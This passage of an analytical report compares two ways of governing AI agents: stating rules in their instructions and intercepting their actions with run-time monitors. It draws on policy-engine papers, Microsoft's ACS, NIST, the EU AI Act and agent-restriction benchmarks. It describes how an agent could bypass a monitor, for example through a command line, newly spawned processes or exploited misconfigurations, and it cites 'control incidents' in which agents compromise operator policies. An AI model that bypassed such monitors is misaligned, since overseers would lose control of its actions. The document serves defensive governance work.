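where ∏ means "multiply together for every policy *j*". Each factor is the chance that the action does not violate one policy. Their product is the chance that it violates none of them, so 1 minus the product is the chance that it violates at least one. Here

v = 1 − (1 − 0.6)(1 − 0.2) = 1 − 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.68.

Multiplying the factors is correct only if the violations are independent, given the information the monitor already has. This may well not hold for policies that use the same state. Violations can still be independent when two policies share an input whose value is known, but not when both policies depend on the same uncertain fact. For example, if two policies both depend on whether a document contains confidential material, the email will violate both or neither.

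In the extreme case, a company enters the same exfiltration policy twice by accident. The formula then gives 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.84 for those two entries, although the email is no more dangerous than before. If nothing is known about how the violations in the original example are related, their scores of 0.6 and 0.2 only narrow the combined probability to between 0.6 and 0.8.

Kaptein and colleagues warn that a large set of policies can block an action that no single policy would block. With ten policies that each score 0.1, the formula gives about 0.65.

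It is also doubtful that the scores are probabilities. An agent's twenty-first step cannot break a limit of 100 steps, so the true probability there is zero, not 0.2. The step-limit score is a warning that grows stronger as the agent nears the limit. Kyvvu's engine treats scores as indicators of severity for now, because converting them into probabilities would require many recorded paths with the actual violations marked. The 0.68 is best read as a fairly high level of concern.

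None of this matters for yes-or-no rules, which Kaptein and colleagues expect to make up the large majority of company policies. Such a rule scores an action 1 if the action breaks it and 0 otherwise. A single 1 makes the combined score 1, and a 0 leaves it unchanged, so the engine flags an action whenever it breaks any of these rules.

### The risk budget and the three interventions

A monitor that blocked every action would prevent all violations, but no useful work would get done. Kaptein and colleagues therefore have the engine maximise the value of completed tasks while keeping the expected total of the tasks' final scores within a risk budget, *B*. If *B* is 0.1, the organisation tolerates an expected 0.1 rule-breaking tasks at any moment. A single task that ended with the email above would exceed that budget several times over.

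However, the final score is only the score of the task's last step. If the agent sent the email and then finished by saving a note on its own disk, the exfiltration policy would return 0 for the last step, and the email would not count toward the total. A company using this budget would do better to count the highest score anywhere on the path.

The engine can respond to a score in three ways. It can let the action pass. It can steer, which means pausing to give the agent a hint, ask a person for approval or alert somebody. Or it can block, which in this model stops the action and ends the task. Each organisation chooses which scores trigger each response.

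Suppose a company steers at 0.5 and blocks at 0.9. The email, at 0.68, waits for a person, who approves it. The approval becomes a new step on the path, and the engine evaluates the email again. Kaptein and colleagues expect that such a step can lower the score, but their exfiltration policy doesn't account for approvals, and the approval uses up one more step. The new score is 1 − 0.4 × 0.79 = 0.684, slightly higher than before. The approval would lower the score only if the company had written that effect into the policy.

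Strands Agents' *Agent Governance Toolkit*, an add-on to a framework for building agents, can allow a tool call, deny it, or guide the agent instead of blocking the call. A denial blocks only that call, so the agent may be able to continue with the rest of its task.

### Where permissions and prompts fit in

Kaptein and colleagues describe access control as a special case of their policy function. An access control rule returns 0 if the type of action is on the agent's allowed list and 1 if it isn't. The rule uses only the agent's identity and the type of action, so details such as an email's recipient don't affect the result.

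The paper does not count prompting as a way of checking actions, because a prompt never evaluates a proposed action. It changes which actions the agent is likely to propose. This can still help a lot, since an engine that receives fewer bad proposals has fewer chances to make a mistake. The paper recommends keeping prompts as one layer among several.

Kaptein and colleagues conclude that only a check at run time can enforce a rule that depends on earlier steps. This is right if the aim is to enforce exactly that rule, because permissions can enforce only a stricter version, such as never giving one agent both a confidential database and an email tool.

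The policies in the model have to be deterministic, so that the same inputs always produce the same score. Otherwise, the engine might allow an action one day and refuse an identical one the next, and an auditor could not reproduce either decision from the records.

Although this seems to rule out using a language model as the judge, which many developers like to do, Kaptein and colleagues allow it by treating the judge's answer as another step on the path. A fixed rule, such as "refuse if the judge called the message confidential", can then act on that answer. An auditor can confirm that the engine applied the rule correctly, but asking the judge again might produce a different answer.

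### Checking before execution and reviewing logs

Log review can't prevent the violations it finds, so Kaptein and colleagues treat it as a fallback for when a company can't intercept actions. For example, a company may rent an agent from a supplier that shares logs but provides no place to attach a monitor.

Log review has one advantage over checking an action before it runs, because a log contains the output. An agent may send a harmless-looking query to a customer database and receive a table of medical details. A check before the query can evaluate only the request. A check between the tool and the model can fill part of this gap. The query has already run by then, but the monitor can still keep the result out of the agent's context window.

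Companies can use the two together. Kaptein and colleagues suggest first running a new policy in a mode that records its scores without acting on them. The company can then compare the scores with a sample of real tasks to see how much useful work the policy would have stopped.

Speed is unlikely to decide whether a company checks actions before they run. Joshi, Finin and colleagues (2026), in *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems*, report that their prototype finishes each check in under 10 milliseconds. Microsoft reports that the policy engine in its Agent Governance Toolkit, software for controlling agents, finishes 99% of checks in under 0.1 milliseconds. Both figures are the developers' own measurements, but even the slower one is small compared with the time a language model usually takes to decide on an action. Waiting for a person's approval or another model's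 opinion takes much longer.

### What a company can settle before the task

Some policies in this model don't need a check at every step. The table lists all eight examples that Kaptein and colleagues give.

| Policy | What it requires | Score | Can the company settle it before the task? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent integrity | The agent's definition matches the registered version | 0 or 1 | Yes |
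| Documentation | The agent has a recorded purpose, owner and risk class | 0 or 1 | Yes |
| Time restriction | The agent runs within the hours allowed for its risk class | 0 or 1 | Yes |
| Personal-data check | A classification step comes before any use of personal data | 0 or 1 | No |
| Approval | A person approves before a high-risk agent acts externally | 0 or 1 | No |
| Data exfiltration | The agent doesn't send out sensitive data | Graduated | No |
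| Information barrier | The agent doesn't combine data from both sides of a barrier | 0 or 1 | No |
| Execution bounds | The agent stays within its step limit | Graduated | No |

According to Kaptein and colleagues, the first three depend only on the agent, so the engine can evaluate them when the company registers the agent or when a task starts. An agent that fails any of them cannot start. So even a model built around interception has a design-time part, although this part consists of admission checks and gives the agent nothing it can use for planning.

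The time restriction may not belong in this group. It depends on the clock as well as the agent, so a long task can pass the check and still run past the permitted hours. Joshi and colleagues cite a joint advisory from the US agencies CISA and NSA and their foreign counterparts, which recommends evaluating policies at every invocation instead of at startup. This is clearly safer for rules about time.

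### The request at 18:30 with a monitor

In the earlier example, an engineer asks for a release of the payments service at 18:30. If the company relies on a monitor and has given the agent no deployment skill, the agent doesn't know about the change window.

The agent looks up the service, confirms that the tests have passed and prepares the release. It then calls the tool that starts the canary release. The monitor holds the call and extracts the facts the rule depends on: the action is a deployment, the target is the live payments service, and the time is 18:40. That time is outside the change window, so the monitor blocks the call and the deployment system never receives it.

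The rule has to apply to the deployment call, not the agent's working hours. If the company used the time restriction from the table, the engine would reject the whole task at 18:30, including the lookups and preparation, which the change window allows at any hour.

What happens after a refusal depends on the system. If the monitor blocks the action in Kaptein and colleagues' sense, the task ends and somebody receives an alert. In AgenticRei, a prototype by Joshi and colleagues, the agent receives a structured message about the policy violation in place of the tool's result. The agent can then tell the engineer about the window. If it received only a bare error, it might mistake the refusal for a technical fault and try again.

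The service stays as it was, just as it would if the agent had read the rule and obeyed it. The monitor ensures this whether or not the agent knows or cares about the rule. But the agent has prepared a release that it can't use that evening.

A monitor can also enforce the order of steps, which the deployment skill could only give as an instruction. The personal-data policy in the table blocks an action unless a particular step appears earlier on the path. A similar policy could block moving all traffic to a new version unless the path contains a successful canary release, and another could require a person's approval first if payments is a Tier-1 service.

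For the release that begins at 15:55, the monitor allows the canary but ten minutes later refuses the call to move the rest of the traffic, because the window has closed. This follows the rule but leaves the service running two versions at once. If the company wrote the rule to cover every change to a live service, the monitor will also refuse a rollback, and 5% of the traffic will go to the new version until morning. To avoid this, the company could exempt rollbacks or allow a canary to start only when the window leaves enough time for the whole release.

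A monitor could also step in before the first tool call. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) proposes seven points for checks, beginning when the agent forms its plan. At 18:30 the monitor would see a deployment in the plan and could refuse it before the agent did any work. This requires the agent to state its plan in a form that software can check. The deployment call would still need its own check, since the agent may depart from the plan. Tallam tested the core of the policy engine on its own and leaves a trial with working agents to future research.

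### Where can a monitor attach?

A monitor controls only the actions that pass through it, so its position matters as much as its rules. In the example, the monitor sat in front of the deployment tool. If the agent had also had a command line and the credentials to deploy from there, it could have bypassed the monitor.

In *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions*, Zexun Wang (2026) describes six ways to connect a monitor to an agent's runtime and rates how well each can intercept actions.

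| Position | How it works | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Inline SDK | Developers build the check into the runtime's own code | Strong |
| Lifecycle hook | The runtime calls the monitor before and after each action | Strong |
| Session adapter | A local program forwards the agent's session and tool events to the monitor | Moderate |
| Gateway | The monitor sits at a connection that requests must cross | Moderate |
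| Bridge | A hosted platform forwards events but keeps control of part of the execution | Selective |
| Observer | The monitor receives records after the action has run | Weak |

The hooks in Claude Code belong in the second row. A company that rents a hosted agent may be able to use only the last two positions.

Wang's ratings are qualitative judgements about how closely a monitor can follow and stop an action. They don't measure resistance to tampering, and ranking the monitors by that could give a different order. A check inside the runtime's code can inspect a great deal, but an agent that can write code might bypass it. A gateway on a separate machine can inspect less and misses anything the agent does locally, but it would be much harder for the agent to change.

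Kaptein and colleagues make a related distinction between voluntary and enforced checks. An agent that calls the monitor of its own accord can skip the call, so an enforced check requires a system in which no action can run without passing through the monitor. They admit that even this assumes the agent has no way around the monitor, and an agent that can run code may start new processes or contact a service directly. They advise companies with high-risk agents to restrict code execution or confine it to a sandbox. To meet Anderson's requirement that the system always invoke the monitor, the company therefore has to build the surrounding system so that the agent can't bypass the monitor.

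The monitor's position also affects how much an approval means. Wang's system records whether a person could have stopped each action or whether evidence arrived only after it ran. Without that detail, a log entry reading "approved" could refer to a decision someone made after data had left the company.

Even a well-placed monitor needs the right information about an action. Wang tested the system on 96 recorded sequences of actions, and it chose the expected response every time. When Wang removed information about an action's external effects, such as whether the destination was public and whether the agent was using a company or personal account, accuracy fell to 87.5%. The test set is private and comes from the system's developer, so the perfect score is weak evidence of performance elsewhere. The drop in accuracy is more informative. An action's name often isn't enough to judge it, because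 "upload file" can mean saving a file to the company's archive or publishing it.

### Microsoft's Agent Control Specification

Each agent framework has its own places to attach checks, so a company that uses several frameworks may have to write the same rule several times. On 2 June, Microsoft announced the Agent Control Specification (ACS), its attempt at a common format (Crumm, 2026, *Introducing Agent Control Specification*). A company lists its policies and the points where they apply in one file, called a manifest. The policies can be written in Rego, the language of Open Policy Agent.

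ACS defines eight interception points. They come in pairs:

- when the agent starts and when it shuts down
- when input arrives and when the final output leaves
- before and after each call to the model
- before and after each tool call

A monitor usually applies rules about actions just before a tool call. In Microsoft's example, an agent may send email only within the company. The manifest attaches a policy to that point, and the policy checks the recipient's address and blocks the email if the address is external. The same manifest works the same way in Python and Node programs.

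In the June announcement, a policy can return one of four verdicts: allow, warn, deny or escalate. A warning lets the action go ahead, while escalation sends it to a person or an approval system. Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification (ACS)*, the guide to the version in its Agent Governance Toolkit, adds a fifth verdict, "transform", which alters the content, for example by removing private details from a message.

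ACS is fail-closed, meaning that if a policy crashes or returns something unusable, the verdict is "deny". Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification*, the documentation page for the same version, applies the same principle to approvals, so an escalated action doesn't run if nobody is available to approve it. The page describes the software as a public preview whose details may change.

ACS makes decisions but doesn't enforce them. The program that runs the agent, which Microsoft calls the host, has to request a verdict at each point and then carry it out. If a developer forgets to connect a tool, ACS doesn't receive that tool's calls, and failing closed doesn't block them because no error has occurred. The host also receives the explanation for a refusal and can either pass it on to the agent or withhold it.

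ACS keeps no memory between checks, so the host must also send a complete snapshot of the facts each time, including any earlier tool calls that a policy depends on. For the change window, the snapshot would have to include the time, because ACS guarantees the same verdict for the same snapshot.

Tallam objects that this kind of arrangement, which packs an agent's history into the input of an engine with no memory, harms both performance and correctness. The performance objection seems weak for most rules, given how little of the path Kaptein and colleagues need to keep. The correctness objection is stronger. A policy against sending external email after a confidential read works only if the host recorded the read, labelled it properly and included it in the snapshot. If the host leaves the read out, ACS will follow its rules exactly and still allow the email.

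Microsoft's promise of deterministic verdicts has a similar condition. A manifest can use classifiers or language models to supply evidence, such as whether a message contains private information. The same evidence always produces the same verdict, but the evidence may vary between runs.

This makes Anderson's third requirement hard to meet. Microsoft keeps the part that produces verdicts separate from the rest, which should make that part easier to test. But a correct refusal also depends on the host that intercepts the call, the code that builds the snapshot, the policy and any classifier that supplies evidence. The requirement applies to all of these parts, and nobody can test a language model's judgement completely.

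## Do AI risk management frameworks prefer design?

According to Bakal, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) stresses in its AI Risk Management Framework that organisations should embed governance from the design phase. NIST does recommend starting early, but this supports Bakal's slogan only if Bakal and NIST mean the same thing by "design".

### Two senses of "design"

For NIST, design is the stage of an organisation's work when people decide what a system is for, what it may do and who will oversee it. In Bakal's slogan, "by design" means that a rule ends up in the information the agent plans with.

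A company can govern from the design phase without governing by design, or the reverse. Suppose the team building the deployment agent decides, before writing any code, that a monitor will check every deployment call against the change window. The team specifies where the monitor will attach and what it will do if it can't read the clock. This team has governed from the design phase, but only by interception. Now suppose another team adds the change window to a skill a year after launch, because the agent has just deployed something at midnight. That team has governed by design, since the rule is now part of the agent's planning, but it did so long after the design phase.

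### What NIST recommends

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is voluntary guidance for organisations in any sector that design, develop, deploy or use AI systems. Bakal's reading has a clear basis in the passage on safe systems, where NIST recommends "starting as early as possible with planning and design" to prevent dangerous failures. NIST also says, in the caption to a diagram of the AI lifecycle, that risk management should ideally start with planning and design.

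In both places, NIST also covers later stages, so a summary that mentions only the design phase leaves out much of the advice. In the caption, NIST adds that risk management should continue throughout the lifecycle. In the safety passage, it also lists simulation and testing, real-time monitoring, and the ability to shut down or modify a system that departs from its expected behaviour, or to have a person intervene.

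The most specific recommendations are in NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), which lists 72 outcomes under four functions called govern, map, measure and manage. Six of the outcomes are closely related to the choice between design and interception.

| Outcome | What NIST recommends | How the deployment team might do it |
|---|---|---|
| MAP 1.6 | The people involved understand the system's requirements, and design decisions take account of social as well as technical effects | Record that releases must stay within the change window |
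| MAP 3.5 | The organisation defines, assesses and documents its processes for human oversight | Decide who approves releases of critical services |
| MEASURE 2.4 | The organisation monitors the system's behaviour in production | Review what the agent deployed and when |
| MEASURE 2.6 | The organisation regularly evaluates safety risks and shows that the system can fail safely | Test what happens if the calendar goes offline during a release |
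| MANAGE 2.4 | Somebody has the means and the responsibility to override or deactivate a system that departs from its intended use | Let the engineer on duty revoke the agent's credentials |
| MANAGE 4.1 | The organisation carries out a monitoring plan after deployment, with ways to appeal, override and respond to incidents | Let engineers challenge a refusal, and investigate each violation |

None of the 72 outcomes recommends giving the rules to the AI system itself. MAP 1.6 calls for "relevant AI actors" to understand the system's requirements, but NIST uses "AI actors" for the people and organisations involved with a system, so this isn't governance by design in Bakal's sense.

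The framework doesn't recommend interception in the strict sense either. A company could meet MEASURE 2.4 with a weekly review of logs and MANAGE 2.4 with an off switch, which stops everything the agent is doing, whereas a monitor can refuse a single call. A company with both could stop the release at 18:30 only if somebody happened to be watching. NIST published the framework in January 2023, before companies commonly gave language models tools to act with, which may explain why its outcomes concern whole systems and not tool calls.

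The order of the list does not give early work priority either. NIST says the actions are not a checklist, nor necessarily a sequence, and lets organisations perform the functions in whatever order suits them. It does expect most to begin with mapping once they have a governance structure. Mapping can end with a decision not to build the system, which is the most thorough form of governance from the design phase. For example, a company that decides no agent should touch its payments service does not need a skill or a monitor for that job.

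Sorting the outcomes by stage can be misleading, however. *Evolving AI Risk Management* (Dotan, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2024) turns the framework into a questionnaire of 60 statements that companies can use to rate their own practices, grouped into three stages: planning and design, data collection and model building, and deployment. It gives MANAGE 4.1 as an example of an outcome that becomes relevant only after deployment. A company can carry out a monitoring plan only then, but if it also waited until then to think about the monitor, it might find that its agent already had several routes to the live system. Anderson's warning about adding security afterwards applies here.

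### NIST's newer guidance on agents

NIST is revising the framework, according to its *AI Risk Management Framework* page. The revision may not affect this question much. The changes NIST lists, which the White House requested in July 2025, only remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion.

Guidance from October 2026 is much more relevant. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices for what the agencies call "super intelligence" or "SI" agents. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* explains that an executive order of 29 September 2026 has US agencies use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", so the term doesn't refer to a more advanced kind of system.

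The agencies wrote the practices mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision, but they think some may also suit companies that deploy such agents. The practices address what the agencies call control incidents, in which an agent takes significant actions that compromise its operator's policies or security measures without instruction from the operator or an attacker.

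The first practice, on designing and implementing technical controls, includes both approaches in Bakal's pair. One item is to give agents instructions that clearly state the task's scope and any restrictions. Another is to write a control policy for defined scenarios and build infrastructure to enforce it automatically. A third is to build mechanisms that can quickly block, contain or terminate an agent's activity. The practice also covers access limits and a monitored gateway for network traffic.

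All of this belongs to a stage the agencies call "Prepare", which comes before any incident. NIST, NSA and CISA therefore put written instructions and automatic enforcement in the same stage. For the deployment agent, the team would write the change window into the skill and specify the check on deployment calls before the agent started work.

The agencies also tell organisations to expect that agents will often find and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities. An organisation that expects this can hardly rely on instructions alone, and it can't assume its monitor will work either. The agencies devote a separate practice to validating and securing monitors, and they recommend that people and AI systems try to defeat the controls before an organisation relies on them.

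NIST is also developing versions of its security control catalogue for single agents and for groups of agents. On 9 November, NIST (2026) released a draft report on attacks against agents and defences against them, with comments open until 18 December. A company that builds its controls around the October practices may have to revisit them within a year or so.

### The order of preference in machinery safety

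A preference for design is easier to find in machinery safety. ISO 12100, the international standard for reducing risk in machines, sets out three steps. The designer first removes hazards or reduces risks through the design of the machine itself. The designer then adds safeguards, such as barriers and emergency stops, for the risks that remain. Finally, the designer informs users of any remaining danger.

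The standard uses this order because a safe shape or a low force is likely to keep protecting people for as long as the machine exists, whereas guards can fail, workers can bypass them, and people may ignore warnings.

Article 9(5) of the EU AI Act has almost the same structure. It applies to providers of high-risk AI systems, meaning companies that develop a system, or have it developed, and put it on the market under their own name. The table compares the two texts and adds a possible equivalent for the deployment agent.

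| Step | A mechanical press | Article 9(5) | The deployment agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe design | Make the opening too small for a hand | Eliminate or reduce risks through design and development, as far as technically feasible | Let the agent prepare releases but give it no means of starting them |
| Safeguards | Fit a guard that stops the press when someone opens it | Where appropriate, add mitigation and control measures for risks that the provider can't eliminate | Have a monitor check the time before each deployment call |
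| Information | Put a warning on the press and explain the danger in the manual | Give deployers information and, where appropriate, training | Tell the engineers about the change window |

Under ISO 12100, the designer carries out all three steps. An engineer designs the guard before anyone builds the press, just as the engineer sets the size of the opening. The order of preference therefore ranks choices made during design, and adding a monitor, which resembles the guard, is one of those choices.

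The rules in a skill are harder to classify. Like the warning on the press, they work only if the reader follows them. But the reader here is the agent, which is part of the machine and not its user. If a provider writes the rules into the system's standing instructions, they are part of how the provider built the system. Article 9(5) also covers measures that only reduce a risk, so instructions that make a forbidden action rarer could reasonably count as design.

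The second reading fits the wording of Article 9(5) better, but the first fits the reasoning behind ISO 12100. Engineers prefer safe design because it keeps working when people ignore warnings. A written rule has the main weakness of a warning, because it fails when the model doesn't follow it. A provider could therefore rely on written rules and still describe its system as safe by design.

The preferred step can also stop a system from doing part of its job, which the comparison with a press can obscure. A press with a narrow opening still stamps metal, but if a deployment agent can't start a deployment, an engineer has to do it instead. A company that wants the agent to do the whole job has to accept some of the risk and move to the second step.

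### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, which includes being able to override an output or stop the system. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) to carry out, or do both.

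Screening job applications is a high-risk use under the Act. The provider of an agent that does this could build in a step that holds every rejection until a recruiter has reviewed it, or it could instruct the employer to have a trained member of staff review rejections before sending them. The software enforces the review only in the first case.

*Final Authority in AI Governance* (Wang, 2026) compares Article 14 with Article 26, which covers deployers. Under Article 26, deployers assign people to oversight, monitor the system and keep its logs, and are free to organise their own resources for this. Wang also compares the EU's approach with those of the United States, Singapore, Japan and Canada. The EU puts more responsibility on providers than the others do, but Wang finds that even there deployers share it.

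Providers and deployers can both use design, by writing instructions, and interception, by attaching a monitor. But local rules, such as a change window, have to come from the deployer because the provider doesn't know them. The provider's design can at most let the deployer add these rules, for example by offering a place to attach a monitor.

In April and May 2026, Henri Sirkkavaara and Remy Wehrung debated how closely someone must oversee an agent to satisfy Article 14. The debate took place in *Article 14 at runtime*, a discussion on a forum hosted by the European Commission. The opening post argues that oversight requires a recorded decision to permit each consequential action, deny it or send it to a person. Its example is an agent allowed to read, export and delete data, actions that together could amount to theft.

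Wehrung replied that the more basic question is why anyone gave the agent all three permissions. Sirkkavaara, defending the post, answered that nobody outside the company can check its reasons for granting them without a record of what the agent did with those permissions. They eventually agreed that accountability for the design and oversight during operation are "interdependent layers".

Wehrung argues for design in the form of carefully chosen permissions. Neither Wehrung nor Sirkkavaara proposed solving the problem by telling the agent not to steal data. Sirkkavaara was also promoting Vaara, an open-source tool that produces this kind of record. The claim that Article 14 requires a decision on every consequential action is an interpretation, and the post acknowledges that the Act doesn't prescribe a technical architecture.

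### When the EU duties apply

None of these duties for high-risk systems applies yet. Most were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that the amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, came into force on 27 July 2026.

The duties now have two start dates, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk systems that are part of regulated products. The timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), which its research service updated in October 2026, also shows the Act taking full effect in 2028.

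Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that one reason for the delay was to give companies the necessary standards and guidelines before the requirements took effect. Article 9(5) doesn't define "adequate" design, but one of those standards could settle whether instructions to a model count towards it.

Many of the AI agents that companies use will never be subject to these duties. An agent that screens job applicants would be high-risk, but one that only deploys a company's software probably would not be.

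### What the Singapore texts add

The *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), came out of a meeting in Singapore in May 2026 and has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. It covers research priorities rather than policy. It uses a defence-in-depth model, which has several layers of protection so that one can catch what another misses. The first three layers are risk assessment, safety methods during development, and control after deployment. The 2026 edition makes society's ability to withstand failures a fourth layer, because a growing number of incidents showed that prevention alone was not enough.

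A companion report on agents sets out ten principles and groups them by stage:

- **Design and development:** least privilege, traceable identity and auditability
- **Testing and deployment:** validated deployment, adversarial resilience and multi-agent stability
- **Operation and monitoring:** runtime assurance, interruptibility, legibility and human oversight

At the design stage, least privilege limits what the agent can reach, while traceable identity and auditability let people find out which agent did what. These principles have little to do with what the agent knows. A monitor needs much of the information that traceable identity and auditability provide. For example, it can't apply a rule about an agent's role without identifying the agent making the call. In this scheme, a good part of the design stage therefore supports checks during operation.

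Bengio and colleagues also caution that the evidence for the ten principles varies. Some principles are well established and have tools that work across different systems, while practices for groups of agents are still being researched. The principles are better read as an outline of the work than as a list of proven methods.

Singapore's government published its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. It recommends that organisations assess and limit risks at the outset, for example by restricting an agent's access to tools and data, and that they define points at which a person must approve an action. Wang reads it as placing responsibility firmly on the organisation that deploys the agent, so that organisation can't substitute the developer's safety work for its own controls.

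### From a framework to a working control

A company can follow a framework closely without changing what its agent does. For example, ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, sets requirements for a company's policies, responsibilities and processes, and auditors can certify the company against it. The certificate is evidence that the company manages AI in an organised way, but a customer can't learn from it whether the change window is written in a prompt or enforced by a monitor.

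Simons and Broniatowski (2026), in *Why AI Governance Frameworks Are Hard to Adopt*, looked for the point at which the NIST framework stops helping. They had a language model, GPT-5.5, play four roles in consumer lending: a senior executive, a business-line executive, a middle manager and the owner of the AI system. Each simulated person applied the framework to either a conventional model that estimates loan risk or a language-model assistant for the staff who assess applications.

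Each role and system had three difficult cases, such as a pattern of decisions that seemed to disadvantage a protected group. Five responses for each combination made 120 in total, which a language model then scored.

The simulated staff had little trouble turning the framework's language into tasks for their own roles, but they had difficulty turning those tasks into decisions. Some roles had less difficulty because they had better access to people with the authority to change something. The framework also fitted the conventional model better than the assistant, because the model has scores and thresholds that a company can check, while many of the assistant's risks come from how staff rely on it.

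Simons and Broniatowski scored a response as plausibly reducing risk only when it described a specific way an action would make harm less likely or less severe. Responses met this standard only when the governance work was useful to the organisation and the framework fully fitted the system, and even then not always.

The results are suggestive at best. No real employees took part, and Simons and Broniatowski don't present the simulation as a prediction of how real people would behave. Since language models produced both the responses and the scores, some of the patterns may reflect how models write about governance. The study also didn't include an agent that acts on its own.

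Still, the difficulty it describes also appears in the deployment example. Suppose an engineer notices that the monitor blocks rollbacks after 16:00. MANAGE 4.1 calls for a way to override the system, but this helps only if the engineer can reach somebody with the authority to change the rule. Likewise, an engineer who notices an outdated skill needs to reach somebody with the authority to change it.

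### How far do these texts favour design?

There is a good case that AI risk management frameworks prefer design. NIST recommends starting with planning and design. ISO 12100 puts safe design first, for a reason that also applies to software, and Article 9(5) keeps the same order. The October 2026 guidance adds a reason specific to agents. If agents often find flaws in the controls around them, removing a dangerous tool is safer than adding a guard they might get around.

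But these texts support restricting what the agent can do, whether through permissions, narrow tools or a decision not to build an agent at all. They give much less support to instructions, including skills, because instructions leave the agent's abilities unchanged.

There is a stronger case that the texts call for both approaches. Article 9(5) of the EU Act includes control measures for risks that design can't eliminate, and Article 14 requires human oversight during use however well the provider has designed the system. NIST's framework combines early planning with monitoring and the means to deactivate a system. The October guidance lists instructions and automatic enforcement separately, so an organisation that does one still has to do the other. Most of this isn't currently required, since only the EU Act is legally binding and its high-risk duties haven't started.

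This second reading is also close to Bakal's position, which is to use both. The framework Bakal cites is weak support for telling the agent anything, because its recommendations are for people. The October 2026 guidance would be a better citation because it explicitly recommends giving agents their limits in writing, although the same list also recommends automatic enforcement.

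## What does an agent gain from knowing its limits in advance?

The case for governance by design rests on four claims about an agent that knows its limits before it starts work:

- It wastes less work on actions that a monitor or sandbox would refuse.
- It finds a permitted way to reach its goal.
- When something refuses one of its actions, it recognises a rule and doesn't mistake it for a technical fault.
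- It carries out duties, such as notifying a team after a release, that it could never learn from refusals.

Bakal argues for the savings in work and the permitted alternatives. All four claims sound plausible, but one can fail while others hold. For example, an agent may understand a refusal and still have no other way to reach its goal.

### How much work do unannounced limits waste?

Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Denied*, measured what security restrictions cost coding agents. They tested 12 models, each paired with a harness (another word for the runtime around a model). Each pair attempted the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line work such as compiling programs and setting up servers. The pairs tried every task three times under each of three policies:

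- **Control:** The agent has administrator rights, full internet access and permission to write to any file.
- **Non-root:** The agent loses its administrator rights.
- **Strictest:** The agent also can't regain those rights, can write to only a few directories, and can reach only a fixed list of 205 internet domains and its own model's provider.

The operating system enforced these limits, and nobody told the agents about them. An agent discovered a limit only when a command failed with an ordinary system error.

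Seven tasks were impossible under the strictest policy. Davidovich and colleagues had a solution to each of the other 82 that complied with it. The table gives the results on those 82 tasks, excluding a few runs that ended in technical errors.

| Policy | Succeeded | Ran out of time | Finished with a wrong solution | Stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 72.5% | 12.0% | 12.8% | 2.4% |
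| Non-root | 66.9% | 14.5% | 15.5% | 2.6% |
| Strictest | 65.1% | 16.4% | 15.5% | 2.7% |

The strictest policy lowered the success rate by 7.4 percentage points. About 59% of the added failures were timeouts and about 37% were wrong solutions. The agents rarely gave up early, with or without restrictions.

Every pair also cost more to run under the strictest policy, with increases across all 89 tasks ranging from 16.0% for GPT-5.6 Luna to 167.3% for Grok 4.5. Smaller cost increases didn't always come with smaller drops in success rate, which fell by 18.0 points for Luna but only 7.1 for Grok. Claude Sonnet 5 had the largest drop, 18.3 points, and cost 21.4% more. Even successful runs on the 82 solvable tasks used 26% more tokens than successful runs without restrictions.

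These are the downsides of restrictions that agents don't expect. The experiment had no group of agents that knew the policy, so it can't show that announcing the restrictions would have helped.

The published costs suggest that telling an agent its limits in advance might save money on impossible tasks. Summed over all twelve pairs, the seven impossible tasks account for about 38% of the extra spending under the strictest policy, although they make up only 8% of the benchmark. The share is about 60% for Grok 4.5. Six of the seven tasks require the agent to write somewhere that the policy makes read-only. An agent that knew about the restriction could have told the user straight away that the task was impossible.

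Other costs would be harder to avoid. Davidovich and colleagues ran two of the solvable tasks 100 times each with Luna, and the median cost of both roughly tripled under the strictest policy. Almost all of the increase came from workarounds, in which the agent abandoned the blocked route and built its tools from source code or found substitute data. An agent that knew its limits in advance could skip the failed attempts, but it would still have to build the tools.

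The agent also has to draw the right conclusion from what it knows. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) gave four models planning problems with solutions of 2 to 30 actions and told them that some problems might be impossible. The models rarely recognised the impossible ones and wasted effort trying to solve them. That warning was general, though, and a specific rule, such as one that makes a particular directory read-only, should be easier to apply.

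Knowing its limits in advance saves an agent less work when the refusal would have come early anyway. *From Craft to Kernel* (2026) tested a monitor on two benchmarks of agent security. On one, 85.3% of its correct blocks came within the first two tool calls, and on the other, 73.8% came at the second or third. In ordinary work a refusal can come much later, for example when an agent has already written and tested a change and then tries to deploy it.

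### Are the rules worth the space they take up?

Telling an agent its limits in advance also has a drawback, since a rule in a context file takes up space in every session. In *From Craft to Kernel*, a message explaining a refusal averaged about 250 to 300 tokens, but the agent received it only if it broke a rule.

A rough calculation can show when a rule saves more tokens than it uses. Let *r* be the length of the rule, *m* the length of the refusal message and *w* the work wasted on the failed attempt, all in tokens. Let *p* be the chance that an agent unaware of the rule would run into it during a session. If an agent that has read the rule always follows it, stating the rule saves tokens when

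*r* < *p*(*m* + *w*).

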